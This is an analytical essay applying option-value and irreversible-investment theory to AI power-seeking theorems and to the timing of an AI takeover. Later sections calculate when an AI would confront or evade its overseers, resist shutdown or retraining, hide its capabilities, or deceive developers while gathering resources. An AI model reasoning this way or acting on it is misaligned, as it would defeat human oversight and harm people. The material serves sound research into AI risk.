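Long menus can also hurt an agent by changing what it notices. The economist Spears models an agent that chooses only from the options it considers, and a larger menu can lead it to consider fewer. For example, a customer might consider all three plans in one shop and all three in another, but only the two best advertised when all six are shown together. This agent values a menu as much as the best option it would consider from it, so it can prefer either of two menus alone to the two combined.

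Spears's agent is sophisticated, meaning that it knows it handles long menus badly, and so it avoids them. In the train ticket example, the traveller paid for flexibility because they knew about a limit. If a limit affects how an agent chooses, and not just what it can predict, knowing about it can instead lead the agent to give up options. A naive agent with the same limit would collect the options and then choose badly among them.

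### Heiner's rule for adding an action

Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), gives a simple rule for when an agent that makes mistakes should allow itself an additional action. Let *p* be the probability that the circumstances are right for the action, *r* the probability that the agent takes it when they are right, and *w* the probability that the agent takes it when they are wrong. Let *g* be the gain from taking it at the right time and *l* the loss from taking it at the wrong time. On average, having the action available adds *prg* − (1 − *p*)*wl*. This is positive only if

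*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left-hand side measures how reliably the agent uses the action. The right-hand side is the reliability that the situation demands.

Suppose an action is right one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), the gain and the loss are both 1, and the agent takes the action 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The agent's reliability ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, but the rule requires more than 9. On average, the agent gains 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from taking the action when it is right and loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from taking it when it is wrong, so having the action available leaves it 0.10 worse off. A perfect chooser, with *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, gains 0.10 from the same action. If the action were right one time in five, the imperfect agent would break even.

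The rule is hardest to satisfy for actions that are useful only in rare circumstances. An agent often keeps these options in case something unforeseen happens, so Kreps's reasoning supports keeping them while Heiner's counts against it. Whether keeping them helps depends on whether the agent can recognise the unforeseen event when it comes. A fire extinguisher is useful on very few days, but almost everyone can tell when there is a fire. Someone who keeps antibiotics at home is more likely to make a mistake and use them for the wrong illness.

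Heiner also holds that agents become less reliable in more volatile surroundings, so fewer actions pass the test and behaviour becomes more rigid. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, points out that an agent that has lost "action flexibility", the ability to vary its actions, can then rely on "state flexibility", which means having an action that works in many states. In one of his examples, the agent has three specialised actions, each of which yields 3 if it matches the state of the world and nothing otherwise, and a general action that always yields 2. If the agent picks the matching action with probability *r*, trying to match yields 3*r* on average, so it should use the general action when *r* is below two-thirds.

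In a later paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli show that volatility may lead an agent to vary its actions more, rather than behave more rigidly, if its accuracy stays the same as the world becomes harder to predict. They think agents most plausibly follow a fixed rule when uncertainty is low, adapt when it is moderate, and return to a fixed rule when it is high. Agents would then want the widest range of specialised options at moderate uncertainty, and the worst forecasters would want fewer.

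### How much competence adds to the value of options

A calculation illustrates how the value of a menu depends on the skill of whoever uses it. Suppose that a menu has *n* options, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of them is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, and one picked at random is worth ½. An agent that finds the best with probability *c*, and otherwise picks at random, can therefore expect

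½ + *c*(*n*/(*n* + 1) − ½).

| Number of options *n* | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Going from two options to 100 adds 0.32 to the expected payoff of a perfect chooser, but only 0.03 to that of an agent that finds the best option one time in ten. If getting the extra options reduced each agent's payoff by 0.1, only the perfect chooser would be better off with them. This difference matters for POWER, the measure used in theorems on power-seeking, because POWER is based on what an optimal agent (*c* = 1) could obtain from a state.

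In this example, extra options never hurt the agent if its competence, *c*, stays fixed, but *c* will usually fall as the number of options grows. An agent that always finds the better of two options is worse off with ten if it finds the best of the ten less than 40 per cent of the time. The example also assumes that new options are as good on average as the old ones. If some of them are traps, an agent that often picks at random can be worse off with them even if *c* stays the same.

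### Options for a more competent later self

One reply is that *c* should measure the agent's competence when it uses the options, not when it acquires them. A first-year medical student knows too little to choose well among ten specialities, but will know far more in five years. In the example, an agent with *c* = 0.1 today and *c* = 0.9 next period expects 0.54 from choosing among ten options now and 0.87 from choosing among them later. At a discount factor of β = 0.9, the later choice is still worth 0.78 today, so the agent should keep options that it cannot yet use well.

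This reply, like the case for waiting for information, depends on how accurately the agent forecasts its own improvement. An agent that expects to make serious mistakes later may want to limit its future choices instead, and savers who expect to make mistakes with their money have a similar problem.

Another reply is that more money, unlike a longer menu, does not require more comparisons. A person whose income doubles can keep buying the same things and save the rest. Money also resembles Langlois's general action, because it is useful in many states of the world and its owner does not have to predict which one will occur. It can also make up for a lack of competence. In a variant of their model, Langlois and Miceli let the agent pay to find out the state before acting. If this costs 1 in the example with payoffs of 3, the agent earns a sure 2, so paying is worthwhile if it would otherwise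 be right less than two-thirds of the time.

This reply answers the argument that long menus are confusing, but it doesn't show that money is worth more to a less competent agent. Someone who invests badly or buys the wrong things gets less out of each additional pound than someone who spends it well, unless they can use it to buy good advice or repair their mistakes. Incompetence most clearly increases the need for resources when an agent has to repeat failed attempts. A cook who ruins half their cakes needs, on average, two sets of ingredients for each good cake, while a cook who ruins none needs one. But each good cake also costs the bad cook twice as much in ingredients, which is a reason to bake fewer or buy them from a shop.

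## What the power-seeking theorems say about keeping options open

An agent in Kreps's theory wants options because it does not yet know what it will want. A group of theorems about AI systems instead assumes an observer who wants to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Most of the others build on results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proved that in many environments, most of the goals an agent could have make it best to keep a wide range of options open.

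They work with a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a certain action in its current one. A reward function *R* gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it visits that state. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of β per step. A policy picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total. Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be the total that an optimal policy earns from state *s*. The POWER of the state is then

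POWER(*s*) = ((1 − β)/β) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or go to a shutdown state, and it can never come back from any of them. Beyond its entrance, each room has a lower and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but if it moves to the upper one, it must return on the next step.

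Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent collects the same reward forever. Each of the two states in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The lower state on the left falls between these values, at 0.59 if β = 0.9, because an agent that prefers the upper state can be there only every other step.

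The first main result is that states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions. One state has more options than another if, after we relabel the states, the agent can do everything from it that it could do from the other, and more. "Most" means that if we take any assignment of rewards to states and list every version made by shuffling the rewards among the states, at least as many versions favour the state with more options as favour the other.

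The second result is about two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a relabelled copy of the other, entering the larger part is optimal for at least as many shuffled versions as entering the smaller one. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left, whatever the discount factor.

In Thorstad's example of the shuffling, an agent values the shutdown state at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2, the two on the right at 1 and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the values of the shutdown state and one of the states on the right, a patient agent goes right. If we instead swap the values of the shutdown state and the lower state on the left, it goes left.

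A further result covers shutdown, but it applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the limiting case as β approaches 1. In a calculation with independent uniform rewards, a long-run agent goes right 47 per cent of the time, left 29 per cent, and to the shutdown state 24 per cent. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees the two entrances and the shutdown state, and picks each a third of the time. The result is the same whether the agent cares little about later rewards or is unable to plan for them. In this environment, a short planning horizon makes an agent more likely to shut down and less likely to choose the room with the most options.

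### Whose uncertainty the average describes

POWER and Kreps's formula have the same mathematical form. Both take the best the agent could do in each of many cases and combine the results. In Kreps's formula, the cases are tastes the agent thinks it might turn out to have, whereas in the theorems they are goals an observer thinks the agent might have. The agent in the theorems knows its goal and acts on it.

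Suppose an agent must choose between a single outcome and a room with three outcomes, from which it can pick one later. The value of each outcome is again an independent draw between 0 and 1. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in the room with probability 3/4, and an observer should bet that the agent will go there. But an agent that knows its favourite outcome goes wherever that outcome is. It does not value flexibility, because the number of other outcomes in the room makes no difference to it.

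If the agent doesn't know its own tastes but will discover them after it chooses, it always goes to the room. The room is worth 3/4 to it on average, and the single outcome only 1/2. This agent does value flexibility, and would give up as much as 1/4 to have it. If it will never discover its tastes, it is indifferent, because every outcome is worth 1/2 to it on average.

In this example, uncertainty about its own tastes can make an agent more likely to choose the larger set. This supports premise 2 of the argument about limited agents, but the support comes from reasoning like Kreps's rather than from the theorems. Under the theorems, three in four agents would go to the room even if every agent had perfect foresight.

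High POWER does not guarantee that most agents will seek a state. In the career example from *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, trade school has more POWER, yet most students who know their goal skip it. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on a state's mean value across goals, whereas the share of goals that favour an action behaves more like a median. If a state is very valuable for a minority of goals, those goals can raise the mean without changing what most agents do.

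### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney obtains similar results without assuming that the agent collects a reward at each step. The agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes, and its goal can be any utility function over those outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. It has more power if this set is larger, and Tarsney considers four meanings of "larger".

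To find out whether agents tend to choose the more powerful position, Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between everything. The results are as follows:

| Meaning of "larger" | When one position gives more power than another | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
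| Inclusion | It offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Chooses it more often than not |
| Interiority | The other position's lotteries all lie strictly inside its set, so it offers more in every direction | Chooses it almost surely |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

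General-purpose resources such as money fit interiority best. If extra money raises an agent's chance of success at any goal, the agent can improve on any lottery it had before. Every agent with a real preference would then accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the money. Tarsney admits that assuming resources help with every goal is quite an idealisation.

Permuted inclusion gives only the weak result because an extra option may never be the best one. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Down offers more lotteries, but an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, one with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

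Many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and dreads the fourth does best in the first position, where it can avoid the fourth for certain. An agent that wants only one outcome does best in the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict choices in cases like these without more information about the agent's goals.

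All four results assume the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. A bounded agent may have no grounds for either belief. For example, suppose one position offers only an outcome worth 0.6, while another offers the same outcome and two more, worth 1 and 0. An agent that will choose well later should take the larger set. A sophisticated agent that expects to pick at random later should take the smaller one, because the larger set is worth only 0.53 to it. A naive agent, which will also pick at random but doesn't expect to, takes the larger set and does worse, so it seeks the same amount of power as a perfect chooser would.

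### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that agents choose optimally. They argue that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect its choice. They call a way of choosing retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a certain swap of parameters reverses every choice of A over B. If *n* different swaps do this and no two produce the same parameter setting, at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

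Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The next table compares five ways of choosing. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, which here means a utility of at least 3. A Boltzmann chooser picks better outcomes more often but sometimes makes mistakes. The last column is calculated from their figures.

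| Way of choosing | Arrangements that favour survival | Arrangements that favour death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 (4 ties) | 2/3 |
| Picks at random | 6 | 0 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for several other decision rules. One of them draws *k* options at random and takes the best, which reasonably models an agent that has time to examine only a few possibilities. Agents can therefore tend to seek power even when they choose quite carelessly and their search is limited.

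But the last column is the same for every rule, because each rule responds only to how good an outcome is, not to which outcome it is. Over all six arrangements, each rule therefore chooses each of the three outcomes equally often. Two of the three involve staying alive, so the agent that picks at random survives exactly as often as the perfect chooser. A limit of this kind leaves the tendency to survive unchanged.

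Limits on what an agent can discover weaken the tendency to keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items would have made it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and suggest that the RL agents of the time were safe mainly because they could not learn the long sequences of actions that seeking power requires.

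The room with three outcomes illustrates the same point. If the agent knows how to reach all three, there is a 3/4 chance that its best available outcome is in the room. The chance falls to 2/3 if it knows how to reach only two, and to 1/2 if it knows how to reach only one. If it doesn't know how to reach any of them, it has no reason to enter.

A bounded agent could still seek power more than an unbounded one, for example if it had a fixed habit of grabbing resources. But the theorems don't imply that cognitive limits produce such a habit.

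### What random goals favour

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but lets it care about everything that happens along the way, including its own choices. In a single choice between two actions, both are then equally likely to be best. With three or more actions, or with a sequence of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. For a random goal, an action with one certain result might be anything from wonderful to terrible. An action with many possible results is valued at their average, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst of several actions. In one of Gallow's illustrations, an agent picks the most predictable of three actions 38 per cent of the time, and the other two 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

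This bias could make limited agents less likely to seek resources, contrary to the claim that cognitive limits make them seek more. The probabilities in Gallow's model are the agent's own, so an agent that forecasts badly may think a complicated plan to acquire resources leaves a great deal to chance. If it can predict its ordinary activities better, its poor forecasts make it less likely to choose the plan. Gallow makes the related point that an agent may avoid cognitive enhancement because it cannot foresee what it would do afterwards.

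The second bias is towards keeping its current desires. Suppose an agent can either choose between *a* and *b* later, or change its desires now so that it will choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can pick the better of two results instead of getting just one. If the values of the three possible results are independent draws, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. In a game where an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, an agent with random desires will probably wait, because its favourite prize is unlikely to be the first. But actions that allow more choices don't always help an agent survive or acquire resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan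 starts with safety, while many start with roulette, such as playing once and then stopping, or playing twice. An agent with random desires is therefore much more likely to play.

### Counting goals and predicting behaviour

Thorstad questions whether counting reward functions can predict anything. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in each of which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the two rooms, so by the same counting argument most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

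One response is to accept this conclusion, which implies that designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Another is that an intelligent agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent does, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number. For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of 97 dream states or three others. Its favourite is a dream state 97 per cent of the time if all the values are independent, but 25 per cent of the time if the dream states share one value.

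A defender can reply that we should count only states that differ in ways relevant to the goals a trained system might have. Developers train systems to do many different things, such as write software or run a warehouse, but seldom reward one kind of sheep-counting over another. The reply is plausible, but it replaces the count of all possible goals with an empirical claim about which goals training produces. Turner and colleagues accept that some of the shuffled reward functions are more likely than others to arise in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They add that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

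Thorstad also argues that how an agent would act with shuffled values is little evidence of how it will act with the values it has. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her acts on that preference, even though the reverse preference is mathematically possible. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of an AI system that has learned reasonable values from reasonable, though imperfect, training.

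Retargetability provides a partial answer, because it concerns the training process as well as the finished agent. If a developer can give a system a different goal by changing the rewards, then a mistake in the rewards could give it an unintended one. Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from different rewards to different internal goals as speculation. How close a well-trained system is to having a dangerous goal depends on how training works, which none of these theorems model.

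### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Even an agent that reliably keeps its options open may have no reason to take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try.

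Gallow adds that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions it faces. But people can also threaten an agent's options, for instance by switching it off. Which effect is larger depends on the agent's situation, so a general preference for more options doesn't determine whether the agent would prefer a world without people.

Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power does not reduce anyone else's. A group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each would happily accept any topping that another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one friend can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot block it. An AI system that buys spare computing time on an open market is closer to the first case, at least while there is plenty available. An AI system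 that needs the only data centre in the region, which people want for something else, is in the second.

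## Whether an AI agent would delay an irreversible seizure of resources

An AI system that takes over a data centre by force can't easily go back to being a trusted customer there. The seizure would be an irreversible investment, and economists have a theory of how long an investor should wait before making one.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through a well-known example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A widget factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 today. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory now brings an expected profit of 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. As in Traeger's examples, the firm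 does better to learn first, even though here waiting means losing a year's sale.

### The investment threshold

In this example all the news arrives at once, after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied an investor who keeps getting news. At any time, the investor can pay a fixed cost *I* for a project worth *V*, and *V* goes up and down at random. Suppose the investor waits until *V* reaches some level *X*. It then gains *X* − *I*, but only after a delay that could be long or endless. Today, the plan is worth

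(*X* − *I*) × (*V*/*X*)*ᵇ*,

where the second factor is the average discount for the delay. The exponent *b* is the larger root of the quadratic equation

½σ²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − δ)*b* − *r* = 0.

Here σ is the volatility of *V* (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), *r* is the interest rate, and δ is the payout rate, the yearly return that the investor misses by not yet owning the project. A low *X* brings little profit and a high *X* takes too long to reach. The best choice is

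*X* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

If *r* and δ are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, the equation reduces to *b*(*b* − 1) = 2, so *b* = 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is now worth its cost, *I*, waiting until its value reaches 2*I* is worth 0.25*I*, while waiting until it reaches 1.5*I* or 3*I* is worth about 0.22*I*. Investing immediately is worth nothing. At a volatility of 40 per cent, *b* falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7*I*.

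Greater uncertainty also makes it less likely that the investor will ever act. In this example *V* has no trend, so the chance that it ever rises from *I* to 2*I* is 50 per cent, and the chance that it ever reaches 3.7*I* is 27 per cent.

For an AI agent considering a seizure, *V* would be the expected value of controlling the resources, allowing for the chance that the attempt fails. The cost *I* would include whatever the agent uses in the attempt and the benefits of cooperation it loses. If the agent's limits make the future more uncertain, then under the formula it should wait for a larger gain before acting. This is the opposite of what the claim about limited agents implies, at least for resources that the agent can get only by an irreversible step.

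The formula assumes, however, that the investor knows what the project is worth today and is uncertain only about how that will change. An agent that forecasts badly may also be wrong about today's value. If its estimates fluctuate with its own errors, the first one to cross the threshold is likely to be too high. A sophisticated agent would correct for this by requiring a larger margin, while a naive one would act too soon.

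Risk aversion can also change the result, because the formula applies to an investor who cares only about the average outcome. In a 1982 working paper, McDonald and Siegel show that more volatility can reduce the value of waiting for a risk-averse investor if the project tends to do well when the investor's other assets do.

### When the opportunity may disappear

If a firm waits too long, a competitor may make its product obsolete. An AI agent could lose its opportunity if its developers shut it down or retrain it, or if a rival takes the resources first. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect on the threshold as a higher discount rate. If λ is this yearly risk, the last term of the quadratic changes from *r* to *r* + λ.

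With a risk of 20 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, the equation becomes *b*(*b* − 1) = 12, which gives *b* = 4 and a threshold of 1.33*I*. The table shows the threshold as a multiple of *I* for other combinations of risk and volatility, with *r* and δ still at 4 per cent.

| Volatility | No risk of losing the opportunity | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
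| 20% | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 1.77 | 1.47 |

Uncertainty is still a reason to wait in every column, but a much weaker one when the opportunity could easily be lost. An agent that expects to operate for a long time can wait, whereas one that expects its developers to replace it soon should either act on a small advantage or not act at all.

The risk of shutdown makes the agent less patient, but it doesn't make a seizure more likely overall. Suppose again that volatility is 20 per cent and the resources are now worth what seizing them costs. With no risk of shutdown, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching its threshold of 2*I*. With a 20 per cent yearly risk, it lowers the threshold to 1.33*I* but has a 34 per cent chance of reaching it before the opportunity disappears. If it kept the threshold at 2*I* despite the risk, the chance would be 8 per cent.

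Several writers on AI takeover describe this trade-off without the mathematics. In *Can the AI afford to wait*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, the AI risks either attempting a takeover before it has enough resources to succeed, or waiting too long and losing the chance. It might lose the chance because its developers change its goals, or because they abandon it after a competitor releases a better model or the board fires the chief executive. Weak systems may face more of this second risk than strong ones, because developers have more reason to replace them.

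Being replaced is worse for an agent if its successor has different goals. A forum question that begins *How much overlap is there between the utility function of* describes a model that expects a smarter one to replace it in about a year. The successor would have a better chance of taking over but would pursue its own goals. Suppose the first model has a 10 per cent chance of success and the successor 60 per cent, and that a failed attempt by the first would alert people and ruin the successor's chances. If the first model values its own success at 1 and its successor's at *v*, it should act first if 0.1 is greater than 0.6*v*, or *v* is below one-sixth.

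An AI agent may have a reason to hurry but be unable to act. According to *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, a system might first develop goals and an awareness of its situation in the middle of training. To keep those goals, it might have to attempt a takeover before the next training step changed them, which would be very difficult for a system at that level of capability.

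### Rivals who might act first

A rival's timing depends on what it expects others to do, whereas the risk λ is the same whatever others plan. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) studies several investors waiting for the same opportunity. Each knows its own cost but not the others', and the first to invest gets everything. Waiting longer increases an investor's profit if it is still first, but also increases the chance that a rival invests before it.

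Suppose three investors have costs drawn evenly from the range 50 to 80. An investor with a cost of 50 should invest when the value reaches 60 or slightly less. Without rivals, it should wait for 75 in one of the two settings that Anderson and colleagues tested, and for 90 in the other. The settings differ in the trend of the value and the risk that the opportunity expires, which matter a great deal to a lone investor but have almost no effect on one with rivals. An investor with the highest possible cost of 80 should invest as soon as it can break even, because if it waited, any rival would invest first.

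In a laboratory experiment, 72 students invested alone and then competed in groups of three. When students were alone, the median investment came at a value of about 80 in one setting and 87 in the other. When they had rivals, it came at 66 or 67 in both settings. The participant with the lowest cost in a group won about 80 per cent of the time. Students with rivals accepted smaller profits as the session went on.

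Competition between AI systems for the same resources could therefore remove most of the patience that uncertainty would otherwise produce. The first attempt to seize the resources would probably come from the system with the least to lose, or from one that underestimates what it has to lose. If each of 20 systems independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging its position so badly that it acts at once, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent, however patient the rest are.

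The rival can also be the people in charge. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a two-stage bargain between humans and an AI whose bargaining position is improving. Humans can halt the AI's development after the first stage, and they do so if they expect the second stage to leave them worse off than halting would. Both sides can end up worse off than if the AI had made a binding promise to treat humans well, but an AI that will soon be stronger has difficulty making such a promise binding.

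Mohseni's AI can also affect how likely humans are to stop it. If humans would halt a highly capable AI, such an AI gains by appearing less capable, as long as hiding its abilities is easy enough and detection is unlikely enough. This applies even to a well-aligned AI that values continuing to operate. A fixed 20 per cent yearly risk is therefore a simplification.

### Which step is irreversible

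The threshold applies only to steps that can't be undone, such as the canal through the Everglades that McDonald and Siegel use to introduce their problem. An investor who could always recover the cost of a project should invest as soon as the benefits exceeded that cost.

Much of what an AI agent might do to gain resources is easy to reverse. If the agent rents computing power by the hour, for example, it can stop paying when it no longer needs it. Uncertainty gives the agent no reason to postpone such a purchase, and may be a reason to make it sooner if the purchase keeps useful options open. Under the theory of irreversible investment, a limited agent therefore has a reason to hold off on seizing resources, but not on gathering them gradually.

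Whether a step is reversible depends on how other people respond. If an agent secretly opens an account to store money, it can close the account later, but it can't undo its developers' discovery of what it did. An agent that is poor at predicting people's reactions may therefore take an irreversible step while believing it is reversible. But if the agent is about to be retrained, waiting is the irreversible choice from its point of view, because it will no longer have the same goals afterward.

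Openly seizing resources could also end the agent's access to things it still needs. In Mohseni's model, an AI that produces only 30 per cent as much without human labour and infrastructure would lose 70 per cent of its output if cooperation ended. This loss shrinks as the AI becomes more independent. An agent that expects to become more independent therefore has another reason to wait, and people who expect this have a reason to act first. Gallow points out that disempowering people could also remove options they would have created.

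Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, proposes that an AI could gradually escape human control by building its own industry in space. It would at first import complex parts from Earth and slowly learn to make more of them itself. During this time, a confrontation would cut off supplies it needed, while continued cooperation would steadily reduce the number of ways people could shut it down.

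Only an agent that can count on lasting a long time can take this path. Potapov thinks the project could take several decades to a century. An agent with a constant 20 per cent yearly risk of being shut down has about a one in 800 chance of surviving for 30 years. Potapov's argument is also qualitative, and he concedes that people may not be able to commit to cooperating for so long.

### Patience in arguments about AI takeover

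Some models of AI takeover give the AI no reason to wait. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an AI that earns a constant reward at each step but might be shut down by its overseers at any time. It can remove this risk by confronting them, at a one-time loss of reward. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, the discount factor β is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. Cooperation is then worth about 50. Confrontation is worth 99 minus the one-time loss, so the AI should confront its overseers if that loss is less than about 49.

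In Saklakov's model, the AI should attempt a takeover immediately or never. Waiting teaches it nothing and doesn't improve its prospects, so if a takeover is worthwhile at all, delay only exposes the AI to more risk. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead led to permanent shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would need a success rate above 51 per cent to be better than cooperating.

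The AI can have a reason to wait if its chance of success is improving. Suppose an attempt would succeed 60 per cent of the time today and 90 per cent of the time in ten steps, and the only downside is the risk of failure. If the shutdown risk is 1 per cent per step, acting now is worth 59 and waiting ten steps is worth 82. If the shutdown risk is 20 per cent per step, waiting is worth only 13.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that wants to tamper with the mechanism that rewards it but expects to be shut down if anyone notices. It therefore hides its intentions and gathers power until it has a workable plan for taking over. The AI delays the irreversible step while continuing to gather resources. This strategy requires it to plan far ahead and keep up the deception throughout.

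Joe Carlsmith, in an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists what an AI would weigh before "going rogue": how likely it is to succeed, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it cooperated instead. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live under a false identity. She has more to lose if she likes her job. Making cooperation better for an AI would likewise raise the cost *I* in the investment formula, which is one argument for offering AI systems guarantees.

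Carlsmith also expects most large-scale attempts to gain power to require considerable patience. An AI that has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. An agent with a short planning horizon can therefore fail to see any benefit in seizing resources, while one with a slightly longer horizon might see the benefit but not the advantage of waiting. Agents with intermediate foresight could be the most likely to act too early.

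### How people learn to wait

Laboratory experiments show how people with limited foresight handle this kind of decision. In *Learning to Wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) had participants watch the value of an investment rise and fall. Participants could invest at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but the opportunity could expire without warning. Each of the 69 participants played 80 rounds, according to *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, an earlier version of the study.

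The experiment had four treatments, which differed in how large a profit participants should wait for before investing. In the treatment with the highest threshold, the best rule was to invest when the investment's value reached 1.8 times its cost. Participants in the treatment with the lowest threshold invested close to the best time on average. Those in the other three invested too early, although they waited for larger profits when the threshold was higher. By the last 20 rounds, their timing was close to the best.

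When participants found that they had invested too early, they reliably waited for more in later rounds. When they missed an opportunity because it expired, they became less patient, and this reaction was stronger on average but varied more from person to person. They also responded too little to changes in volatility and in the risk of expiry, the two quantities that move an AI agent's threshold in opposite directions.

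People don't always act too early. In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), 162 students guessed which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One urn had six white balls and four black, and the other had the reverse. A correct guess earned 20 Australian dollars. Before guessing, students could pay to see balls drawn from the urn, at $0.10, $0.50 or $1 per ball depending on their group.

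The best strategy was to continue until one colour was ahead by five balls at the lowest price, two at the middle price and one at the highest. This makes the guess right about 88, 69 and 60 per cent of the time respectively. The students bought too little information when it was cheap and too much when it was expensive, and so lost 10 to 25 per cent of what they could have earned. Over 80 rounds they came closer to the best strategy, except when information was cheap.

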